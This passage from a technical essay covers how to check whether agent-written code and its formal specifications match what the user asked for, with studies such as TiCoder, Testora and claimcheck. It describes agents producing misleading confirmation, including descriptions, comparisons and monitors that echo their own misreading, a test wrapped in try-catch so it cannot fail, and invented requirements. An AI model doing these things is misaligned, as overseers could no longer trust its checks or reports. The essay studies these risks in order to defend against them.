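The first was in the part that reads ZIP archives, which had no theorems, so the proofs did not cover it. A ZIP file's header gives the size of each compressed item, and the reader requested that much memory without comparing the figure with the size of the file. A 156-byte file whose header gave a size of several exabytes crashed the program. An attacker could use such a file for a *denial of service*, making the program unavailable to its users. The ordinary `unzip` program checks the size first.

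The second bug was in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store *n* bytes, the runtime requested 24 + *n*, with the extra 24 for bookkeeping. On a 64-bit computer this sum wraps around at 2<sup>64</sup>, so for the largest possible *n*:

24 + (2<sup>64</sup> − 1) ≡ 23 (mod 2<sup>64</sup>)

The Lean runtime set aside 23 bytes and then allowed a read of up to 2<sup>64</sup> − 1 bytes into that space. The overflow affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point. Lean proofs assume that the runtime works, so no specification of lean-zip would have prevented this bug, which belongs to the model gap.

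A third failure is that the tool accepts a bad proof. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, from September 2026, shows Lean 4.33.1 accepting a very short proof of a theorem that took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. The proof exploits a function that extracts part of a text. If you ask for one byte at an extremely distant position, the function's logical definition gives an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole original.

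Lean has an optional proof method, `native_decide`, that runs compiled code and trusts the answer. Because the two versions of the function disagreed, one could use them to "prove" that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and from that contradiction prove any statement. Trail of Bits stress that the fault was not in Lean's *kernel*, its core proof checker. The command `#print axioms` lists what a proof assumes, including the added trust in the compiler. Lean's developers merged a first fix within about three hours and removed the remaining mismatch five days after the report.

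The specification was fine in this case, since the statement really was Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof was worthless. A backwards `prune` with a matching postcondition has the opposite problem:

| Case | Specification | Proof | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backwards `prune` | wrong | valid | in the specification and the code |
| ZIP reader | missing | none | in code that nobody verified |
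| Lean runtime | not the cause | valid | in software that the proof assumes is correct |
| "Proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem | right | invalid | in a tool that the proof method trusts |

*Finding False Assurance in Formal Verification of Software Systems* (Ji, 2023) shows that such problems can arise at virtually every stage of verification, including in the hardware. Some have purely technical remedies. For example, Lean's developers host independent versions of the kernel so that people can compare their results. Comparing kernels would not expose the backwards `prune`, however, because they would all accept a valid proof of it.

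Limited coverage isn't a defect if the people who publish a proof are clear about it. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026), agents proved 22 theorems about parts of a widely used C decompression library. The theorems guarantee memory safety if callers meet the stated preconditions and certain other functions satisfy their contracts. People kept control of the specifications while agents worked on the proofs. The work also exposed undefined behaviour in the library when the decoder receives no input.

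### Testing a specification

A specification with quantifiers such as "for all" may not be something you can run, but you can still test it on examples. Take a pair of an input *i* and its correct output *o*. Lahiri defines two measures for a specification *S* and a set *T* of such pairs:

- *S* is *sound* on *T* if *S*(*i*, *o*) holds for every pair in *T*.
- *S* is *complete* on *T* if *S*(*i*, *o*′) fails whenever *o*′ is a wrong output, made by altering *o*.

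Soundness here means accepting correct behaviour, and completeness means rejecting wrong behaviour. Staats and colleagues use the two words the other way round for test oracles.

Suppose a log has entries for days 7, 8 and 9, and the cutoff is 8. The correct output is days 8 and 9. Four altered outputs are day 7 alone, day 9 alone, an empty list and all three days:

| Specification of `prune` | Accepts the correct output? | Altered outputs it rejects |
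|---|---|---|
| backwards | no | 3 of 4 |
| one-way arrow | yes | 2 of 4 |
| conclusion repeats the assumptions | yes | 0 of 4 |
| exact | yes | 4 of 4 |

The backwards specification is unsound, and the one-way and vacuous ones are incomplete. The exact specification passes all of these tests even if the nightly job calls `prune` with a cutoff 30 days in the future, because the tests don't check the job.

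An altered output can still be correct. If order doesn't matter, for example, a good specification should accept [3, 2] as well as [2, 3]. Lahiri therefore measures completeness as the share of altered outputs that the specification rejects. The measure's quality also depends on the alterations, which should resemble mistakes that people and AI systems make.

#### Detecting vacuous specifications

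Contradictory assumptions need a little more care. A contract has the form pre(*x*) ⇒ post(*x*, *y*), and if no input can meet the precondition, this is true for every *x* and *y*. A test of the whole implication would pass. Ye and colleagues avoid this by testing the two parts separately:

| Test | What must hold |
|---|---|
| valid input *x*, correct output *y* | pre(*x*) ∧ post(*x*, *y*) |
| invalid input *x* | ¬pre(*x*) |
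| valid input *x*, wrong output *y*′ | pre(*x*) ∧ ¬post(*x*, *y*′) |

The first test fails if the assumptions contradict each other, because pre(*x*) is then false. The third fails if the postcondition is always true.

VeriSpecGen splits a request into small requirements and writes tests for each one, so a failed test shows which clause of the specification needs repair. In one example, the request is to find the most frequent element of a list, with a rule for ties. In the list [1, 2], each number appears once, and the rule excludes 2 as the answer. The first specification accepted 2, so the system repaired the clause about ties and left the others alone.

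Another approach, which Ji's tool FAST automates, is to alter the program and check whether it still meets its specification. If it does, the specification doesn't constrain whatever was changed. FAST then uses the program's tests to guess whether the gap is intentional. It helped confirm 13 gaps in the specifications of the Diem payment system and 21 in those of an Amazon library for encrypted connections. Both projects already used formal verification.

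FAST finds specifications that are too weak, but, like a mutation score, it misses specifications that share the code's error. If the code and the specification of `prune` are both backwards, the specification rejects the corrected program, and FAST counts that rejection in the specification's favour.

#### Where the right answers come from

All these methods need someone or something to decide which outputs are correct, so testing a specification has the same oracle problem as testing a program. Suppose the agent that misread the request produced the pairs in *T*. For the three-day log, *T* would list day 7 as the correct output and days 8 and 9 together as a wrong one. The backwards specification would then count as sound and complete, and the exact one as unsound.

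Ye and colleagues get their correct outputs by running a reference implementation, which either comes with the problem or is written by a language model. They sensibly avoid deriving the specification from that code, because it may have bugs, but a bug can still affect the specification through the test outputs. If the reference implementation does the opposite of what the problem asks, the tests will reject a correct specification, and the repair step will try to change it to match the wrong outputs.

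The user ultimately decides whether a specification is right, and concrete examples make that decision easier. A user who can't read Dafny can still see that [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] have elements in common, so an empty list is the wrong result.

Mathematicians who use AI to formalise theorems often have no program to run, so they check the statement by reading it closely. *Aligning Information Theory and Formal Verification* (2026) describes a formal proof about how far one can compress data when some loss is acceptable. The researchers wrote and checked the main definitions and the theorem's statement before letting AI help with the proof. They still found, on a later reading, that the AI had used a weaker notion of "achievable" for the case exactly at the theoretical limit. They corrected the statement and proved the stronger version.

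*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a larger project, in which language models wrote all the Lean code for a result in quantum complexity theory. Automated checks confirmed that the proof had no unfinished steps and relied only on standard axioms. But Lean can't check whether the formal statement matches the theorem in the published paper, so one of that paper's authors and the project team read the statement and every definition it depended on, looking for weakened conclusions and unintended assumptions.

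### How well models write specifications

*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on the 164 short Python exercises in HumanEval. Each model was given the description and a correct implementation, and wrote a specification for Rocq. To pass, the specification had to accept every correct example (about 756 per exercise) and none of ten wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which did best in a preliminary comparison of provers, tried to prove that each specification accepted the examples.

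| Model | Specifications that compiled | Specifications that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 78.0% | 28.0% |
| GPT-5 | 67.1% | 15.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 59.8% | 14.6% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 4.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.5% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 7.9% | 1.2% |

These low scores probably understate the quality of the specifications. When experts wrote the specifications and Gemini attempted the same proofs, only 30.5% were shown to accept every correct example. Presumably most of the experts' specifications were right and Gemini couldn't complete all the proofs. A specification can therefore fail because it is wrong or because the prover is weak, and the score doesn't distinguish the two.

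Yang and colleagues found that the models' first difficulty was writing valid Rocq, and that they seldom specified the wrong behaviour. The exercises are simple and each model was given a correct implementation, so there was little to misunderstand. Every specification that accepted all the correct examples also passed the check on the wrong ones, which suggests that omissions like the one in "common elements" were rare. But the check was fairly lenient, because if a model judged that a specification rejected a wrong example, nobody tried to prove otherwise.

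Other benchmarks give very different figures. On the specification task of Verina, a Lean benchmark, Ye and colleagues reached 86.6% with VeriSpecGen and Claude Opus 4.5. Their method beat simpler ones by up to 31.8 percentage points, so a good part of the score comes from testing and repairing the specification instead of accepting the first attempt. On CLEVER, which also uses Lean, Yang and colleagues reported an end-to-end success rate of 0.621%. To succeed, a model must write a specification, prove it equivalent to a hidden one written by a human, write a program, and prove that the program is correct.

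The 86.6% and the 28.0% don't measure the same skill either, since the languages, exercises and scoring all differ, and VeriSpecGen could revise its work. These results all predate the strongest current models, which would probably do better.

Older evidence from real software is encouraging. In an experiment Lahiri reports, models wrote postconditions from natural-language descriptions of Java methods in Defects4J. The postconditions caught one in eight of the real bugs, including some that Daikon, an established tool, had missed. Daikon infers conditions from a program's runs, so it can encode a bug as intended behaviour.

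## Checking behaviour against evidence of intent

A check can expose a shared misreading only if its expected behaviour comes from a source the misreading didn't affect, such as the user, an older version, another program, or documentation written before the change.

### Asking about cases where readings differ

The user is the best source, but few users will read a page of code or a Dafny postcondition. TiCoder, a system that goes back to *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), asks about single examples instead. TiCoder would handle Lahiri's ambiguous request to remove duplicates from a list like this:

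1. The user describes the function.
2. A language model writes several candidate programs and several tests.
3. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate.
4. It shows the user the test that splits the candidates most evenly.
5. The user answers that the test should pass, that it should fail, or that the function isn't meant for such an input. In one variant, the user also types the right output.
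6. TiCoder discards the candidates that contradict the answer, then picks another test.
7. After a few questions, it returns the remaining candidates along with the tests the user approved.

For step 4, let *a* be the number of candidates that pass a test and *b* the number that fail it. The test's score is

min(*a*, *b*) / max(*a*, *b*)

Suppose three of five candidates keep one copy of a repeated number and two drop it:

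| Test | Pass | Fail | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 gives 1, 2, 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 gives 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |

The second test makes the better question, because either a yes or a no eliminates at least two candidates.

Any non-empty log separates backwards candidates for `prune` from correct ones. But if the model misread the request every time, all the candidates agree, every test scores 0, and a tool that queries the user only about disagreements has nothing to show. The tool should therefore show the user at least one ordinary example even when the candidates agree. A user who sees a ten-day log, a cutoff of 8 and a result of days 1 to 7 will reject that result, which eliminates every candidate.

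Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, tried the method on 15 programmers, a mix of people from industry and PhD students. Each had three small tasks. For each task, the programmer saw five functions and had to find the right one. Four were faulty functions that a model had written, and the fifth was the correct solution from the MBPP exercises. They did one task without help and the other two with different versions of TiCoder, which asked about two tests:

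| Help from TiCoder | Correct answers | Average time | Reported mental load (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 328 seconds | 45 |
| User accepts or rejects the test's output | 84% | 284 seconds | 28 |
| User types the output | 64% | 254 seconds | 30 |

The rise from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, but the rise to 64% and the differences in time were not. The researchers chose the tests so that correct answers would remove one or two of the wrong functions. The study therefore shows that good questions help, but not that TiCoder would find equally good ones for a large program. Lahiri points out that generating enough candidates takes a lot of computation for large pieces of code, and that nobody yet knows how to capture the intent behind a change to existing code.

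Users can also answer wrongly. One task was to find the smallest number, counting from 0, that was missing from a sorted list. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw the output 0 accepted it, but when people had to type the output themselves, half typed 3. Fakhoury and colleagues suspect that some users would also have accepted a 3 if the test had shown it. A wrong answer makes TiCoder discard every correct program, so the researchers recommend letting users skip a question.

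They also ran TiCoder on larger benchmarks, using a reference solution instead of a user to answer its questions. On the MBPP exercises, the share of tasks on which GPT-4's first suggestion was right rose from 67% to 82% after one question and to 84% after five. Those figures are an upper bound, since the reference solution never gives a wrong answer.

TiCoder could even help reveal that the guard in `prune` is unneeded. When asked whether `prune(None, 8)` should return an empty list, the user might answer that nobody should ever pass it `None`. TiCoder can't use that answer to discard any candidates, but a reviewer could take it as a reason to remove the guard.

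### Showing what changed

If `prune` already exists, its old behaviour is a record that the new code can't have influenced. A tool can run both versions on the same inputs and show the user the differences. Suppose `prune` was correct until an agent reversed the comparison. The tool would report that a ten-day log with cutoff 8 used to give days 8 to 10 and now gives days 1 to 7. The user can reject that change without seeing any code.

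Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, describe a large-scale version. Meta's system looks for tests that pass on the old code and fail on the new:

1. A model infers what a change is for from its title, its summary and the code.
2. It lists ways in which an attempt to do that could go wrong.
3. For each risk, it makes a faulty copy of the old code.
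4. It writes tests that pass on the old code and fail on the faulty copy.
5. The system runs those tests on the actual change and keeps the ones that fail.

This method produced at least one failing test for 7.9% of the changes it examined, compared with 4.0% for a simpler version that assumed the change itself was a bug. Most of these failures only reflect behaviour that the engineer meant to change, so automated filters discard the failures most likely to be false alarms.

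The engineer doesn't have to read the remaining tests. They read a message describing the difference, for instance that an expression "used to evaluate to true, but now evaluates to false", and say whether that is expected. Becker and colleagues sent such messages to 41 engineers. Eight confirmed a bug, and four of those bugs would have caused serious failures in production.

The method works because the engineers knew what their changes were for. Asking the agent that wrote the backwards `prune` would not reveal the bug, because the agent would say it expected days 1 to 7.

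Comparing new behaviour with old also doesn't show which version is right. If the old `prune` was backwards and the agent fixed it, the report contains the same two lists in the opposite order, so somebody has to know whether the user wanted the change.

Pradel (2025), in *Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle*, looks for evidence of intent in the text of the pull request. The tool, Testora, runs generated tests on the code before and after the change, and a language model compares any difference in behaviour with the pull request's title, description, commit messages and discussion. One SciPy pull request was supposed only to let a function accept other kinds of arrays, but it also changed the function's result for the same list of numbers from 2.3588 to 2.5285. Nothing in the description called for a different result, so Testora reported it, and SciPy's developers confirmed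 and fixed the bug.

Testora found 30 pull requests with unintended changes across four Python projects. In 19 of them the change introduced a bug, and in the other 11 it fixed one that the developers hadn't known about, so an unintended difference doesn't mean that the old version was right.

Pradel also labelled 164 differences by hand and found that 139 were intended. A tool that reported every difference would therefore be right about 15% of the time. Testora's reports were right 58% of the time, and it caught 60% of the unintended differences. It used GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is long out of date. Checking a pull request took about 12 minutes of computing and cost about a third of a cent.

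A bigger worry with agent-written code is that the agent may also write the description of its change. If it writes "keep entries older than the cutoff", Testora will classify days 1 to 7 as the intended result, even if the user asked for something else. The comparison therefore has to use the user's own request.

Comparing versions helps little with the guard. The only difference is that `prune(None, 8)` used to crash and now returns an empty list, which looks like an improvement. Testora probably wouldn't report it, because it ignores differences that appear only on illegal inputs.

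### Comparing with a trusted implementation

A new function has no old version to compare it with, but another program may already do the same job. For instance, Testora found an operation on SciPy's sparse matrices that gave a different result from NumPy's matrices, and SciPy's developers agreed that this was a bug.

For `prune`, a database could serve as the trusted program. Load the ten entries into a table, run this command, and see what remains:

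```sql
DELETE FROM log WHERE day < 8
```

Days 8 to 10 remain, so the backwards `prune` gives a different result from the database on the first log anyone tries. Repeating the comparison on thousands of random logs takes almost no effort, and a person needs to look only at the logs where the results differ.

But somebody has to choose the command. An agent that thinks `prune` should return the old entries might run this instead:

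```sql
SELECT * FROM log WHERE day < 8
```

The database correctly returns days 1 to 7, and the agent can report that its function agrees with software that millions of people rely on. So besides trusting the program, the user has to know that the agent gave it the right task.

The trusted program can have bugs or follow different conventions. One tool might delete entries dated exactly on the cutoff while another keeps them, and neither would be wrong. The comparison is most useful when two programs have to agree in order to work together, as with a Zstandard decoder that must read files from other people's compressors.

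Often there is no trusted implementation to compare the new function with, which may be why the user asked for it. If there is one, that may be the most useful finding. For example, an agent looking for a trusted way to delete old log entries might discover that the logging service already deletes them every night.

### Deriving properties from documentation

Documentation often contains general claims about what a function does, and a tool can test those claims on random inputs. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025), by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere, describes an agent that does this for Python packages. The agent reads a function's documentation, name, types and source code, and looks at how other code calls it. Then it writes properties the function should have, tests them, and decides whether each failure is a real bug. Its instructions limit it to properties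 supported by the documentation, the comments or the way other code uses the function, and forbid testing those that merely seem plausible.

The agent ran on 933 modules from 100 packages and wrote 984 bug reports. Maaz and colleagues had a model score the reports, set aside the lowest-scoring fifth, and checked a random 50 of the rest. Twenty-eight of the 50 described valid bugs, and 16 of those were worth reporting to the maintainers. Two reviewers judged the reports separately at first and agreed only modestly (a kappa of 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Among the 21 reports that scored highest on an improved scale, 18 were valid and 17 were worth reporting.

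They sent five of the most interesting bugs to the maintainers:

| Function | Property | What the agent found | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| `random.wald` in NumPy | random samples are never negative | some were negative | fix accepted |
| `slice_dictionary` in AWS Lambda Powertools | joining the slices restores the dictionary | it returned the first slice again and again | fix accepted |
| `calculate_label_colors` in tokenizers | the result is a valid colour code | a bracket was missing | fix accepted |
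| `item_hash` in a CloudFormation tool | different inputs give different hashes | every list gave the same hash | fix submitted |
| `easter` in python-dateutil | Easter falls on a Sunday | some dates weren't Sundays | not a bug |

The `easter` report was a false alarm. Easter falls on a Sunday, and anyone can reproduce the non-Sunday dates in the report, but they came from an option that uses the Julian calendar. The maintainers said this behaviour was intended, though they admitted it was confusing. Someone also reported that `LookupDict`, in the requests library, didn't behave like a Python dictionary. Its name and code suggest that it should, but a maintainer had already explained in 2022 that it was never meant to.

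A second account of the project, *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, describes a test that passed when it shouldn't have. The agent had put the whole test inside a try-catch block, which intercepts errors, so the test couldn't fail. The agent, which had been instructed to examine passing tests as well as failing ones, noticed the block and removed it. The test then failed, revealing a real bug. The agent was less reliable at repairs. Its proposed fix for `random.wald` was wrong, and the researchers had to find the faulty calculation themselves.

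The computing cost was $5.56 per report. Maaz and colleagues divide this by the 56% that were valid and get $9.93 per valid bug. This figure leaves out the cost of human checking and assumes that the reports they set aside were as likely to be valid.

If the documentation for `prune` contains the user's own sentence, "remove log entries older than the cutoff", the agent can derive the property that no entry in the result is older than the cutoff. A backwards version that returns only the old entries fails this test at once. But coding agents usually write the documentation as well as the code. If the documentation says "returns the entries older than the cutoff", the agent derives the opposite property, and the backwards version passes thousands of random tests. The calling code is then better evidence. If the nightly job saves the result of `prune` as the new log, the result should presumably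 contain the recent entries.

Callers also provide evidence about the guard. The agent is instructed to check which inputs a function receives, and a search for calls to `prune` would find only the nightly job, which always passes a list.

### Translating a specification back into plain language

A user who can't read Dafny can still read an English version of the specification. This approach caught the mistyped number sequence in the case Vojdani describes. The tool claimcheck automates it, and Socket's *claimcheck* page has the documentation and test results. The tool takes a list that pairs each requirement with the Dafny theorem that supposedly covers it. One model translates the theorems into English without seeing the requirements. A second model compares each translation with its requirement and marks the pair as confirmed or disputed.

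The first model must describe the theorem without access to the request. For the backwards `prune`, it would be given only the postcondition and might output "the result contains exactly the entries dated before the cutoff". The second model would compare that with the request, "remove log entries older than the cutoff", and should flag the mismatch. If the first model had been given the request, it could easily describe the theorem in the request's words and hide the reversal.

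The tool's developers tested it on 36 pairs from five small programs. Eight of the theorems were deliberately bad, for example because they were true of any program or covered only some cases.

| Method | Correct verdicts | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Two models, translation done blind | 96.3% | 3 |
| One model, asked to translate before comparing | 86.1% | 1 |
| Claude Code with everything in view | 69.4% | 1 |

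A tool that confirmed every pair would score 77.8%, because 28 of the 36 pairs were good. Claude Code scored lower than that. The best method made four mistakes in 108 verdicts, but only 24 of those verdicts concerned bad theorems. If all four mistakes were confirmations of bad theorems, it got a sixth of those 24 verdicts wrong. The methods also used different models and formats, so the blind translation may not explain the whole difference in scores.

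Checking all 36 pairs took under two minutes and two model calls, so time and compute are hardly obstacles. The weak point is again the text that the formal conditions are compared with. *lemmascript-claimcheck*, a version of the tool for another verification system, compares them with a plain-English contract written next to the code. If an agent wrote that contract from its misreading, the conditions and the contract will match.

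A theorem about the guard would translate accurately as "given `None`, the function returns an empty list". But claimcheck starts from a list of requirements, and no requirement mentions `None`. If a theorem doesn't truly match any requirement, that suggests nobody asked for the behaviour it describes.

### Revising after deployment

Some mistakes become visible only when people use the program. Krentsel and colleagues propose a second loop around the one in which an agent edits code until the tests pass. When the program does something unacceptable, the people responsible for it should:

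1. keep the evidence needed to reproduce the behaviour;
2. work out whether the fault lies in the program, the requirements, the assumptions about its environment or the tests;
3. revise whatever was at fault;
4. let the agent work on the program again;
5. release the new version gradually, with a way to undo it.

The second step matters for `prune`. The user's sentence was right, so the requirement needs no change, but somebody has to correct both the code and the tests that enforce its fault. In other cases, the code did what the requirement said, and the requirement has to change. For example, if users complain that `prune` deletes entries with damaged dates, somebody has to add a rule for those entries.

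Because waiting for complaints is a poor way to discover that a program deletes the wrong data, Krentsel and colleagues recommend testing a new version in stages. It runs first on recorded data, then alongside the real system without affecting it, and then for a small group of users. A trial run of `prune` could list the entries it would delete each night, and the user would see yesterday's entries on the list. The researchers would also require explicit approval for anything irreversible.

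Agents can write monitors that raise an alarm when a program breaks a requirement. An agent that misread the request would write a backwards monitor that raises an alarm whenever recent entries survive. Krentsel and colleagues warn that monitors derived from the same documents can share those documents' omissions, and they want operators to review the monitors and also collect independent measurements.

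Real use also provides evidence of whether a change was pointless. A counter in the guard could show that the guard hasn't run in six months, though that wouldn't prove it useless, because storage faults are rare. The proposal as a whole is untested. Its parts are standard practice in running large services, but Krentsel and colleagues report no measurements of how well the loop works for code written by agents.

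### How much human attention these checks need

Each of these checks needs a person at some point, but the time required varies widely. In Fakhoury and colleagues' study, answering two questions and choosing a function took between four and five minutes. Engineers at Meta took a few minutes at most to dismiss a false alarm, and sometimes only seconds. Maaz and colleagues paid experts to review the most serious bugs that the property-testing agent reported, and the experts spent an average of an hour on each.

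The difference comes largely from the form of the question. Becker and colleagues note that an engineer can quickly tell whether a value should have changed from true to false, but can take far longer to judge a change in the order of items inside a large data structure. They estimate that a system could tolerate about ten times as many false alarms if it asked only the easy kind of question. The question about `prune` is very easy, since the user only has to look at a few dates.

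Checks that ask the user only short questions can still require work at other stages. Becker and colleagues' engineers analysed 600 failing tests by hand to learn which ones were worth a message, and the automated filters later cut that kind of review by about 70%. A comparison with a trusted program needs almost no attention once it is running, but someone must first check that the two programs are supposed to do the same thing. With claimcheck, the user has to read only the disputed sentences, provided the list of requirements is right.

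Krentsel and colleagues expect human judgment to become the scarcest resource in software development, because a company can buy more computing but not more of the people who know what a program is for. They would have an agent interrupt those people when it finds a case on which reasonable readings of the requirements differ, or one unlike any they have ruled on, such as a first refund of over a thousand dollars after thousands below a hundred. The backwards `prune` meets neither condition, because the request has one natural reading and the case is ordinary. To catch that error, an agent would have to show them an example even when it saw nothing to ask about.

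They also warn that people who see only the rare, difficult cases may lose the practice they need to judge them.

### Evidence that somebody needed the change

The checks above turned up a few hints that nobody needed the guard in `prune`, such as callers that never pass `None`, but none of the checks was designed to test whether a change should exist. To judge that, the agent needs evidence that someone needs the change, usually a requirement from the user or a reproducible complaint.

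Suppose the nightly job did crash last week, and the log shows that `prune` received `None`. An agent can run the old code on the same input and check that it fails. If there is no such record, or the old code handles the input correctly, the agent should leave the code alone. The agents in FixedBench could have applied this rule, since the bugs they were asked about no longer occurred.

A real requirement has to come from outside the agent. Krentsel and colleagues give an example of hallucination in which an agent makes a key-value store delete entries after thirty days, although nobody asked for that. An invented requirement can look just like a real one in the agent's plan, but a reviewer should be able to trace a real one to the user's words or to a record that existed before the agent started work.

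Even a real, reproducible fault may not justify a change. Anyone could reproduce the odd Easter dates, but the maintainers wanted them left alone. Of the 28 valid bugs in Maaz and colleagues' sample, 12 weren't worth reporting. An agent could fix any of those 12 and add a test that fails before the change and passes afterwards, but the maintainers would still have to review code that hardly anyone needed.

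A complaint also doesn't establish which fix the user wants. If the nightly job crashed because the storage system failed, the user has a real problem but may still prefer the crash to a guard that lets the job wipe the log. Before adding the guard, the agent could ask whether `store.load()` ever returns `None` and what should happen to the log if it does.
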